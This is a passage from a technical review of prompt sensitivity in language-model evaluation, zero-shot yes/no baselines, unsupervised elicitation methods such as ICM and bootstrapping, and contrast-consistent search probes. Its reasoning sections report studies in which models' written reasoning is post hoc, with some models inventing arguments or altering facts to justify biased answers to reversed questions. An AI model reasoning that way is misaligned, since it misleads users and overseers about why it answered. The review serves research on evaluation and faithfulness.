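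In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions but kept the template fixed. They report two further figures: the share of questions a model gets right with every wording, and the share it gets right with at least one. They treat the second as an estimate of the knowledge a model contains but doesn't reliably retrieve. This is plausible for open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it fails for yes/no questions, because a model that answered at random each time would get 97% of them right with at least one of five wordings.

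### How researchers found the problem

Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some gave sensible instructions, and others were irrelevant or deliberately misleading. Models trained on a few examples often learned about as fast with the irrelevant or misleading prompts as with the sensible ones.

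Conversely, later studies found that accuracy could change a great deal when the meaning stayed the same. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only separators, capital letters and spacing. Sadrieh reports that they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, using more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that the choice of paraphrase changed which models ranked highest.

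Cao and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best. The standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for this model than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.156 against 0.133), so the larger model's scores were no more consistent.

These are mostly maximum effects on models from 2024 or earlier. They show that a bad template can ruin a measurement, but a typical one distorts it much less.

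### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked why prompts with the same meaning produce different probabilities. They treat the model as a function of its hidden state h at some layer. For a small change in h, the change in the log probability of an answer satisfies approximately

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the two prompts' hidden states, and the gradient measures how strongly log p responds to changes in h. If the product on the right were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability.

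Liu and Chu found that in Llama3.2-3B, the size of Δh grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the last. By contrast, an image classifier brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They concluded that language models push equivalent prompts apart.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length one for the image classifier, which makes a distance above 2 impossible. The figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and hidden states generally get longer in later layers, so some of the growth may reflect length alone. A high upper bound also means only that a large change in probability is possible. Still, the bound correlated with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity within each family of models, and sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer.

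They also measured how much of the variation in an answer token's logit the template and the question each explained. They combined 12 templates with 500 examples from each of several datasets and ran the resulting prompts on 11 models with up to four billion parameters. The template explained more of the variation than the question in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

If a template raises the logits of "Yes" and "No" by the same large amount, the margin between them does not change, because the effects cancel as they did in Guo and colleagues' comparison of "True" with "False". A large effect on individual logits therefore does not mean that the template usually decides the answer. The same analysis on margins would be more relevant to a yes/no baseline.

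In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models. They expressed the log odds of the correct answer as a sum of effects, one for each combination of words in the question and options. For example, the words "green" and "hand" have a joint effect because "green hand" means a beginner. They then changed a detail of the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and measured how much each effect changed.

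In their example questions, 60–80% of the notable effects reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half even when the model gave the same answer. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models, and larger models less than smaller ones. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Solved examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity.

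Faghih and colleagues measured answers across six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models were more consistent. This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' result, but the two studies measure different things. Changes in individual effects can cancel out in the sum. Even when the sum changes, the answer may stay the same, though a small change can flip an answer whose margin is close to zero.

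### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual multiple-choice questions with survey items about politics and values. They tested four families of instruction-tuned models, and measured the consistency of each answer as

C(i) = (count of the most common answer to question i) / (number of prompt versions)

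A value of 1 means that the answer never changed. With only two possible answers, C(i) cannot fall below 0.5. Average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for survey items, but the gap varied greatly with the kind of change:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Survey items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
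| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Synonyms and equivalent instructions affected the two kinds of question almost equally. Survey items were less stable than the other kind mainly when the answers were presented differently. Leaving out option order, which matters less for a yes/no template that doesn't list options, raises the averages to 0.91 and 0.86.

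Weak preferences may explain part of the gap. A factual question often gives the model strong evidence for one answer, whereas a survey item may leave it with almost no preference, so a small shift is enough to change its answer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found some evidence linking confidence to stability when MedGemma 4B judged clinical instructions. Answers that never flipped tended to have a large lead over the alternative, but the correlation was only 0.20, so an answer with a large lead can still change when the prompt is reworded.

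### A defect of models or of scoring?

Researchers disagree about whether these results come from unstable models or poor measurement. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring largely explains them. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. On multiple-choice tests, they first scored the four open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They then let the models write their answers and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each reply matched the correct answer.

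On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation across 12 templates; 1.7 would fit.) The models' rankings also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

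Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If a model scores 25% with one template but 90% with another, the low score suggests a failed readout rather than missing knowledge. Hua and colleagues also found that a well-designed rule could do as well as a judge. On maths problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Their check with human markers is less favourable to their conclusion. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues present as high agreement. On the other 27%, the model answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. That share ranged from 12% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science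 questions. Rigid scoring cannot explain these changes, because people marked the answers.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with open answers. They discarded rewordings that failed automatic checks of meaning, and human annotators judged that 92–98% of the remaining pairs of questions had the same meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original SimpleQA wordings and 38.4% when they took its most common result for each question across wordings, but the two results differed on 14% of questions.

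Some of those differences do not affect correctness. Faghih and colleagues marked factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a difference. Qwen3-0.6B had an accuracy of 0.0% on SimpleQA with every summary they used, but its results differed on 9% of questions.

The evidence from both sides is therefore compatible, because good scoring makes average accuracy much more stable even though many individual answers still change. Hua and colleagues' results are reassuring for an experimenter who needs only the average, but not for someone who relies on a particular answer.

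Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording arises because many studies use minimal prompts that never state the task or list the permitted answers. They compared ten such prompts per dataset with ten that gave clear instructions, using five models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across the clear ones, though average accuracy was just three points higher with clear instructions. On a set of news articles, however, clear instructions lowered the accuracy of all the models.

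With minimal prompts, the answer words often had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, which fits the view that the readout fails. But Pecher and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states, which bypass the output words, and on multiple-choice questions these probes were about ten points less accurate with minimal prompts. If the readout were the only problem, the probes should have done equally well with both kinds of prompt. A minimal prompt seems to change what the model computes as well as how it expresses the answer.

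When a model is the judge, its verdicts can also depend on how its own prompt is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. Hua and colleagues' results hardly changed when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but they did not report varying the judge's instructions.

This dispute has limited practical effect on a yes/no baseline that compares probabilities. The baseline uses the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, so its sensitivity to wording is real whatever the cause. But the cause matters for deciding what to fix. To investigate it, an experimenter can run the same templates again and let the model write its answers. If the spread disappears, the scoring probably caused it. If individual answers still change with the wording, better scoring won't be enough.

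### Frontier models

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst version of each kind:

| Model | Typos, spacing and word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
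| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt badly affected the smaller open models but hardly affected the two commercial ones. Typos lowered every model's accuracy, but they damage the question itself, so they are weak evidence of how much the choice of template matters. Paraphrasing is closer to writing another template, and of the models in the table, only GPT-5 lost more than a point from it. All these figures are somewhat too large because they come from the worst of several versions.

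Even small average losses can reorder models with similar scores. A single change of this kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

The clinical study by Kolbeinsson and colleagues is smaller but uses actual yes/no questions. After they optimised the prompts for accuracy, three rewordings changed 8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, 25% of GPT-OSS-20B's and 31% of Llama-4 Maverick's. These figures are rough because each test had 50 examples, but the gap between Haiku and the other two is large.

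There is less evidence on newer models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how models' choices between risky options changed with the prompt. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had very different stability scores, so models of the same generation can still differ widely. Choices about risk have no correct answer, so the results don't show how much accuracy on factual questions would vary.

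### How many templates to use, and how to combine them

If the experimenter draws templates from a large pool of reasonable wordings, the mean over T templates has a standard error of about

(standard deviation across templates) / √T

With the 4.6 points from the invented example, this is 2.1 points for five templates, 1.5 for ten and 1.0 for twenty. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread and ranking consistency on ARC-Challenge as more than 100. Ten or twelve is therefore a sensible default, and a small pilot will show whether the spread is large enough to need more. Extra templates do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few questions.

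The templates should differ in more than a synonym or two. Kamal and colleagues' results suggest varying the layout and the presentation of the answers as well as the instruction. A language model can write the variants, but someone should check that they keep the same meaning. Romanou and colleagues warn that a model's paraphrases may be easier for other models to understand than human wording, which would make the spread look too small.

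As with bias corrections, it is best to choose the templates before looking at any accuracies. The experimenter can still drop a template for a fault visible without labels, such as a very low total probability on the answer words, if the rule is also set in advance. Pecher and colleagues found that the probability of the answer words correlated with a prompt's accuracy at 0.76, 0.53 and 0.34 in three Llama models. This makes the probability useful for catching a broken template but not reliable for picking the best one.

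Averaging the accuracies of different wordings shows how well a typical single prompt performs. The experimenter can instead combine the answers to each question, either by majority vote or by averaging the margins after correcting each template's bias. Combining answers often gives a higher accuracy because errors specific to one wording partly cancel. On GSM8K's maths problems, GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% across Faghih and colleagues' wordings, while its majority result was correct on 93.6% of questions. The original wording alone scored 94.0%, so voting recovered most of the accuracy lost to rewording but did not improve on the original.

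Both kinds of average are zero-shot, but they suit different comparisons. A single-prompt mean should be compared with a probe that reads one prompt at a time, and a combined baseline with a probe whose outputs the experimenter also combines over the same templates. Burns and colleagues reported the spread across prompts for both their probe and their baseline.

Picking the template with the highest test accuracy, like picking a bias correction that way, uses the test labels, so the result is no longer zero-shot. Part of the gain is luck. If ten templates are equally good and sampling gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best will beat the average by about 2.4 points. That is more than half of the four-point lead of Burns and colleagues' probe over the corrected baseline. If the templates really do differ, the choice also uses information about the task that a zero-shot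 experimenter would not have.

An experimenter who has labels can choose the template on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. As with RBCorr, any probe compared with the baseline should then have the same labels. The probe's template should also be chosen in the same way, because the probe's accuracy depends on the wording too. Comparing a probe's best template with the baseline's average would give the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge.

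## Strengthening the baseline with examples, consistency checks and reasoning

A model can score badly on yes/no questions because it doesn't know the answers or because the prompt doesn't make clear what it should judge. Averaging over templates may not separate these causes, since every zero-shot template can leave the task equally unclear. A better test is to give the model help that contains no information about the correct answers. If accuracy rises, the model already had an ability that the zero-shot prompt failed to bring out.

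### Base models that score near chance

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested base versions of Llama 3 on three yes/no tasks. The models judged whether a solution to a GSM8K maths problem was correct, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was true, and whether one chatbot reply in the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless than another. TruthfulQA collects questions that people often answer with a misconception. Zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised to make base models behave like assistants.

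The researchers then labelled the training questions with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which doesn't use the correct answers, and fine-tuned the same models on those labels. The table compares the resulting models with ones fine-tuned on other labels. It includes a fourth task, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, on which people scored 60%.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Dataset labels |
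|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

If these results hold, the near-chance scores came mostly from models that had not grasped the task.

### How internal coherence maximization works

The algorithm searches for the set of labels D that fit together best according to the model. It scores each set by

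U(D) = α × Σ log p(label i | question i, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high if the model would predict each label when shown all the other labelled questions as solved examples. Giving every question the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty for logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

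Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the reverse. The second makes the same comparison between writing correct code and hacking the tests that check it. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Two of these favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so neither pair's labels help to predict the other's. The remaining two are the correct labelling and its exact opposite, which is just as regular. The model can prefer the correct one only because it already associates "harmless" with honesty.

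The search starts with about eight randomly labelled questions. At each step, it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled questions, repairs any contradictions and recomputes U. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it keeps the change with a probability that is lower for larger falls and later in the search.

ICM can only find a concept the model already has. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance on them.

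### Examples with random labels

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the ingredients of ICM separately on the same four datasets. The simplest was to put a few questions from the dataset in the prompt and label half of them "True" and half "False" at random. These examples show what the questions look like and which words to answer with, but not which answers are correct. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, two such examples closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples.

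On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to about 61%, which puts the zero-shot score near 51%. Adding more randomly labelled examples didn't help, but 16 correctly labelled ones reached about 68%. So about 10 of the 17 points gained over zero-shot prompting required no information about which solutions were right. On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples added about 13 points. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example scored within one point of correctly labelled examples.

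Some of this gain may be bias correction, because a prompt with equal numbers of "True" and "False" could make a biased model's answers more balanced. To check, an experimenter can compare the prompt containing random examples with a zero-shot baseline that already has a corrected threshold, or compare the AUROC of the two prompts.

Researchers had already disagreed about how much random labels hurt performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by at most about five points for nearly all models. In response, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported tasks where the drop was much larger. On film reviews, accuracy was 90.3% with correctly labelled examples, 75.5% with no examples and 53.6% with random labels.

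On a paraphrase test in the same study, accuracy fell from 68.4% without examples to 59.7% with correct ones, but this doesn't show that the examples reduced the model's ability. Without examples, the model seems to have given the same answer every time. The study reports an F1 score of 40.6% for that condition, which is the average over the two classes for a model that always gives the same answer when 68.4% of the labels match it.

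Random labels also lowered accuracy on the author-gender task, where the zero-shot score was already about 75%. They seem to help when the model scores near chance because it hasn't identified the task, and to hurt when it has identified the task and the wrong labels contradict the answers it would otherwise give. This is only a rule of thumb, since it rests on so few datasets.

### The trailing space

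Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the ICM code ended with a space. The usual token for "True" includes a leading space, so it is unlikely to follow a prompt that already ends in one. In training text, a separate space token tends to come before a number. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but adding a space to the end of the prompt changed the continuation to "1300KM from Spain". On the yes/no tasks, the most probable continuations were also mostly numbers. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly for zero-shot prompts and more for prompts with random examples, so the error may have lowered the scores that Wen and colleagues reported.

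Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call the general fault the partial token problem. It occurs when a prompt stops partway through a token that the model would otherwise have predicted whole. After "natural language processin", a small Llama 3.2 model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. The model almost always saw "processing" as a single token in training, so a split into "process" and "in" strongly suggests a different word.

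In English, ending the prompt with a complete word and no space avoids the problem. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14–25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer, so a natural-looking template can still fail. The lm-eval testing software moves stray spaces from the end of the prompt to the start of each answer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes.

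The author-gender task shows how much a weak baseline can matter. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and 80% with many correct examples. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, a gap of three points instead of 15. They don't know why the results differ, but suspect the prompt format contributed. Anyone who relied on the lower baseline would have credited ICM with uncovering an ability that the model mostly shows when simply asked the question.

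### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own answers and works in rounds:

1. Ask the model a random subset of the questions zero-shot and record its answers.
2. Put eight of those questions and answers in a new prompt, half answered "True" and half "False", and use it to label another subset.
3. Repeat with more examples, such as 32 or 128, taken from the latest answers.

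On TruthfulQA, each round of bootstrapping brought accuracy closer to the level reached with correctly labelled examples, while accuracy on GSM8K took two rounds to improve much. Using only the answers the model was most confident in as examples helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after that. When Shrivastava and colleagues also removed contradictions between rounds, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples.

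Bootstrapping also takes much less compute than ICM. To score a new label, ICM recomputes the probability of every label already in the set, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of questions. ICM took hours on four high-end chips to label 256 questions with a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log probability:

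log p(a₁ | q₁) + log p(a₂ | q₂, q₁, a₁) + log p(a₃ | q₃, q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂) + …

Here each aᵢ is the answer to question qᵢ. Bootstrapping approximately maximises this sum, and ICM maximises a close variant in which each answer depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring coherent answers protects against overfitting, with the best guarantee when the model's distribution over answers is close to the one that produced the correct labels. The methods should therefore fail when the two distributions are far apart. If a model has learned a common misconception, for example, the wrong answers may be more coherent than the true ones, and each round will reinforce them. Canavan and colleagues found that these methods do worse on less convenient datasets, which a later section covers.

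### Enforcing consistency

An experimenter can use logical relations between questions to correct answers as well as to spot errors. For GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues take the solution with the highest margin. If that margin is positive, they mark the solution as correct along with every other solution that reaches the same number, and mark the rest as incorrect. With invented margins for four solutions to one problem, the rule changes two judgments:

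| Solution | Final answer | Margin | Judged separately | After enforcing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | −0.2 | No | Yes |
| C | 8 | +0.4 | Yes | No |
| D | 12 | −1.1 | No | No |

For comparisons, the experimenter asks the question both ways round and gives "Yes" to the version with the higher margin. This removes any answer bias that the two versions share. Suppose the margin is e + b for "Is X larger than Y?" and −e + b for the reverse, where e is the evidence that X is larger and b is the bias. Then

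e = ½ [margin(question) − margin(reversed question)]

b = ½ [margin(question) + margin(reversed question)]

If the margins are −0.4 and −1.6, the model answers "No" both times. But half their difference, e, is +0.6, which favors X being larger, and their average, b, is −1.0. Unlike a balanced threshold, this calculation needs no assumption about how many answers in the test are "Yes".

The GSM8K rule needs several candidate answers to the same problem, but in real use a question often comes with only one. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore applied consistency only to training questions when they compared methods.

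Consistency rules can also leak the correct labels. The TruthfulQA rule in the ICM experiments, which Shrivastava and colleagues kept for comparison, groups answers by whether their true labels match. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, four candidate answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, share a label. The model must accept all four or reject all four, so if it recognises one obvious error, it must reject the others too. This probably inflated the TruthfulQA results, though Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

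Researchers also disagree about which part of ICM matters most. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, although on Alpaca the labels almost always collapsed into a single answer without the consistency rule. In comments on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one co-author later doubted that mutual predictability was essential, and a researcher who had tried to replicate the work found that consistency mattered more. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Given these problems, the simpler methods are a safer choice for a baseline.

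None of these techniques supplies knowledge the model lacks. When Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 questions, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 more points. Fine-tuning on the model's own labels gained less or nothing, and accuracy sometimes fell to 50–55%. The extra correct labels probably taught the models something new.

### Letting the model reason first

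In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which a single-pass readout doesn't allow. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared the two approaches for 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or reply contained an equals sign.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on four tasks with two possible answers. Their prompts contained four solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results. They also trained a probe on the hidden states just before the reasoning began, to predict which answer the model would eventually give. The table averages their results over the five models:

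| Task | Direct answer | After reasoning | Probe's AUROC for the model's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the answer was nearly always readable before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely changed average accuracy. On the logic task, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer while writing. But the effect of reasoning on accuracy varied widely between models. It lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on anachronisms by 10.4 points and raised the 7B version's by 11.8.

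*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, a probe could predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning more accurately in larger models than in smaller ones. A strong model may therefore have less need for written steps on factual questions.

How much reasoning appears to add also depends on what the experimenter counts as a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two methods: asking for the final answer without any working, and writing the opening of the answer themselves, then stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. When 29 open models were only asked to leave out the working, their replies exceeded 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and many of these replies contained reasoning. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the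 answers were still that long.

The commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on competition maths when measured against the requested answers, but 16.0 against the forced ones. It had given long replies to 79% of the questions. If long replies are about as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

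gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long replies) × gain over forced answers

This gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

These were mostly open-answer questions, but a written yes/no baseline can also contain hidden reasoning, so the share of long replies should appear next to its accuracy. Reading the margin from one token avoids hidden reasoning. Ariel and colleagues also found that five solved examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples therefore appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points when the models could write freely, but to raise it by 2.9 points when the answers were forced.

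Another common upgrade is to sample several reasoned answers and take the majority. For a yes/no question, this helps only if the model is right more than half the time on that question. With five samples, a 70% chance of a correct answer rises to 84%, but a 30% chance falls to 16%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that in all ten comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, wrong answers agreed with each other more often when reasoning was on. Agreement among samples is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

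Reasoning can also change how a model interprets a question. In an example from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a reasoning model rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and answered "yes", while ordinary reasoning gives "no". This counts as an error only if the dataset's labels follow ordinary reasoning. Reasoning can also strengthen a bias toward "No", as Song and colleagues found.

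### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Written reasoning doesn't guarantee consistent answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 frontier models and one base model on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", filtered so that exactly one answer in each pair should be "Yes". Each model answered every question ten times, with instructions to reason step by step.

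Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" 99% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation was correct that the two lie in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "No" 63% of the time, now with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs of reversed questions, models changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

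Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward "Yes" or "No" on that kind of question. They found contradictions in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 0.04% with it. These criteria leave out occasional contradictions, so the total number of contradictions is higher.

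Longer reasoning did not always help. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the rate. The model gave no definite answer at least once on 27% of questions with the short limit and on 6.5% with the long one. With the long limit, it sometimes invented reasons for an answer.

The reasoning may justify an answer that the model was already likely to give, and probes found signs of the bias before the reasoning began. But the wording of a question might also affect which facts the model recalls. Recall can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of contradictory pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

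These models are from 2025 or earlier. A more recent study of yes/no questions about mathematical images, *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026), found that reasoning improved accuracy and made answers to a question and its negation more consistent in three of four models. The fourth did not follow the instruction to reason. Reasoning may well reduce contradictions, but asking the reversed question is still the only direct way to find those that remain.

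### Cheap upgrades, in order

An experimenter can add these steps one at a time and report the accuracy after each:

1. Remove any trailing space and inspect the tokens at the end of the prompt. This costs nothing and assumes nothing about the questions.
2. Correct the threshold. The assumption depends on the method. A balanced threshold, for example, assumes a known label split.
3. Ask each question in reverse and compare the margins. This doubles the number of prompts. It assumes that exactly one version has the answer "Yes" and that both versions have the same bias.
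4. Add two to four examples with random labels. This needs a few unlabelled questions and assumes that the model has not yet grasped the task. The baseline is no longer strictly zero-shot, but it still uses no correct answers, so it can be fairly compared with a probe trained without labels.
5. Run two rounds of bootstrapping. This needs a few hundred unlabelled questions. It assumes that the first answers are better than chance and that the errors don't form a coherent pattern of their own.
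6. Remove contradictions between rounds. This assumes that the logical relations follow from the questions alone and not from their labels.
7. Let the model reason before it answers. This assumes that written steps help with the task, and it makes the margin less informative. To keep the comparison fair, the probe should read hidden states from after the same reasoning.

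## Comparing the baseline with probes trained without labels

Zero-shot prompting became the usual baseline for probes with Burns and colleagues' 2022 study, which introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). The significance of CCS's four-point lead over a balanced baseline depends on how CCS works and how the researchers compared it with prompting.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with contrast pairs, such as "Is 22+59=237? Yes" and "Is 22+59=237? No". The experimenter runs both texts through the model and records the hidden state at the last token of each. Call these vectors φ⁺ and φ⁻. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. The effect of the last word is much the same for every question, so the experimenter removes it by subtracting the average "Yes" vector, μ⁺, from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector, μ⁻, from each "No" vector:

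φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺

φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

The probe turns each of these vectors into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ · φ̃ + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only θ and b, to minimise the average over all pairs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs one half would satisfy it perfectly, so the other term, the confidence loss, pushes at least one of the probabilities toward zero. Some examples show how they work together:

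| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is yes. They may differ slightly, so CCS averages them:

p(yes) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

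This average is above one half exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, so b has no effect on the answer. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, which matters less. Without the rescaling, the decision rule is

answer "Yes" if θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) > θ · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The right-hand side is the average of the left-hand side over the questions. CCS therefore has a built-in bias correction of the same form as batch calibration. Comparing it with an uncorrected baseline gives it an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge.

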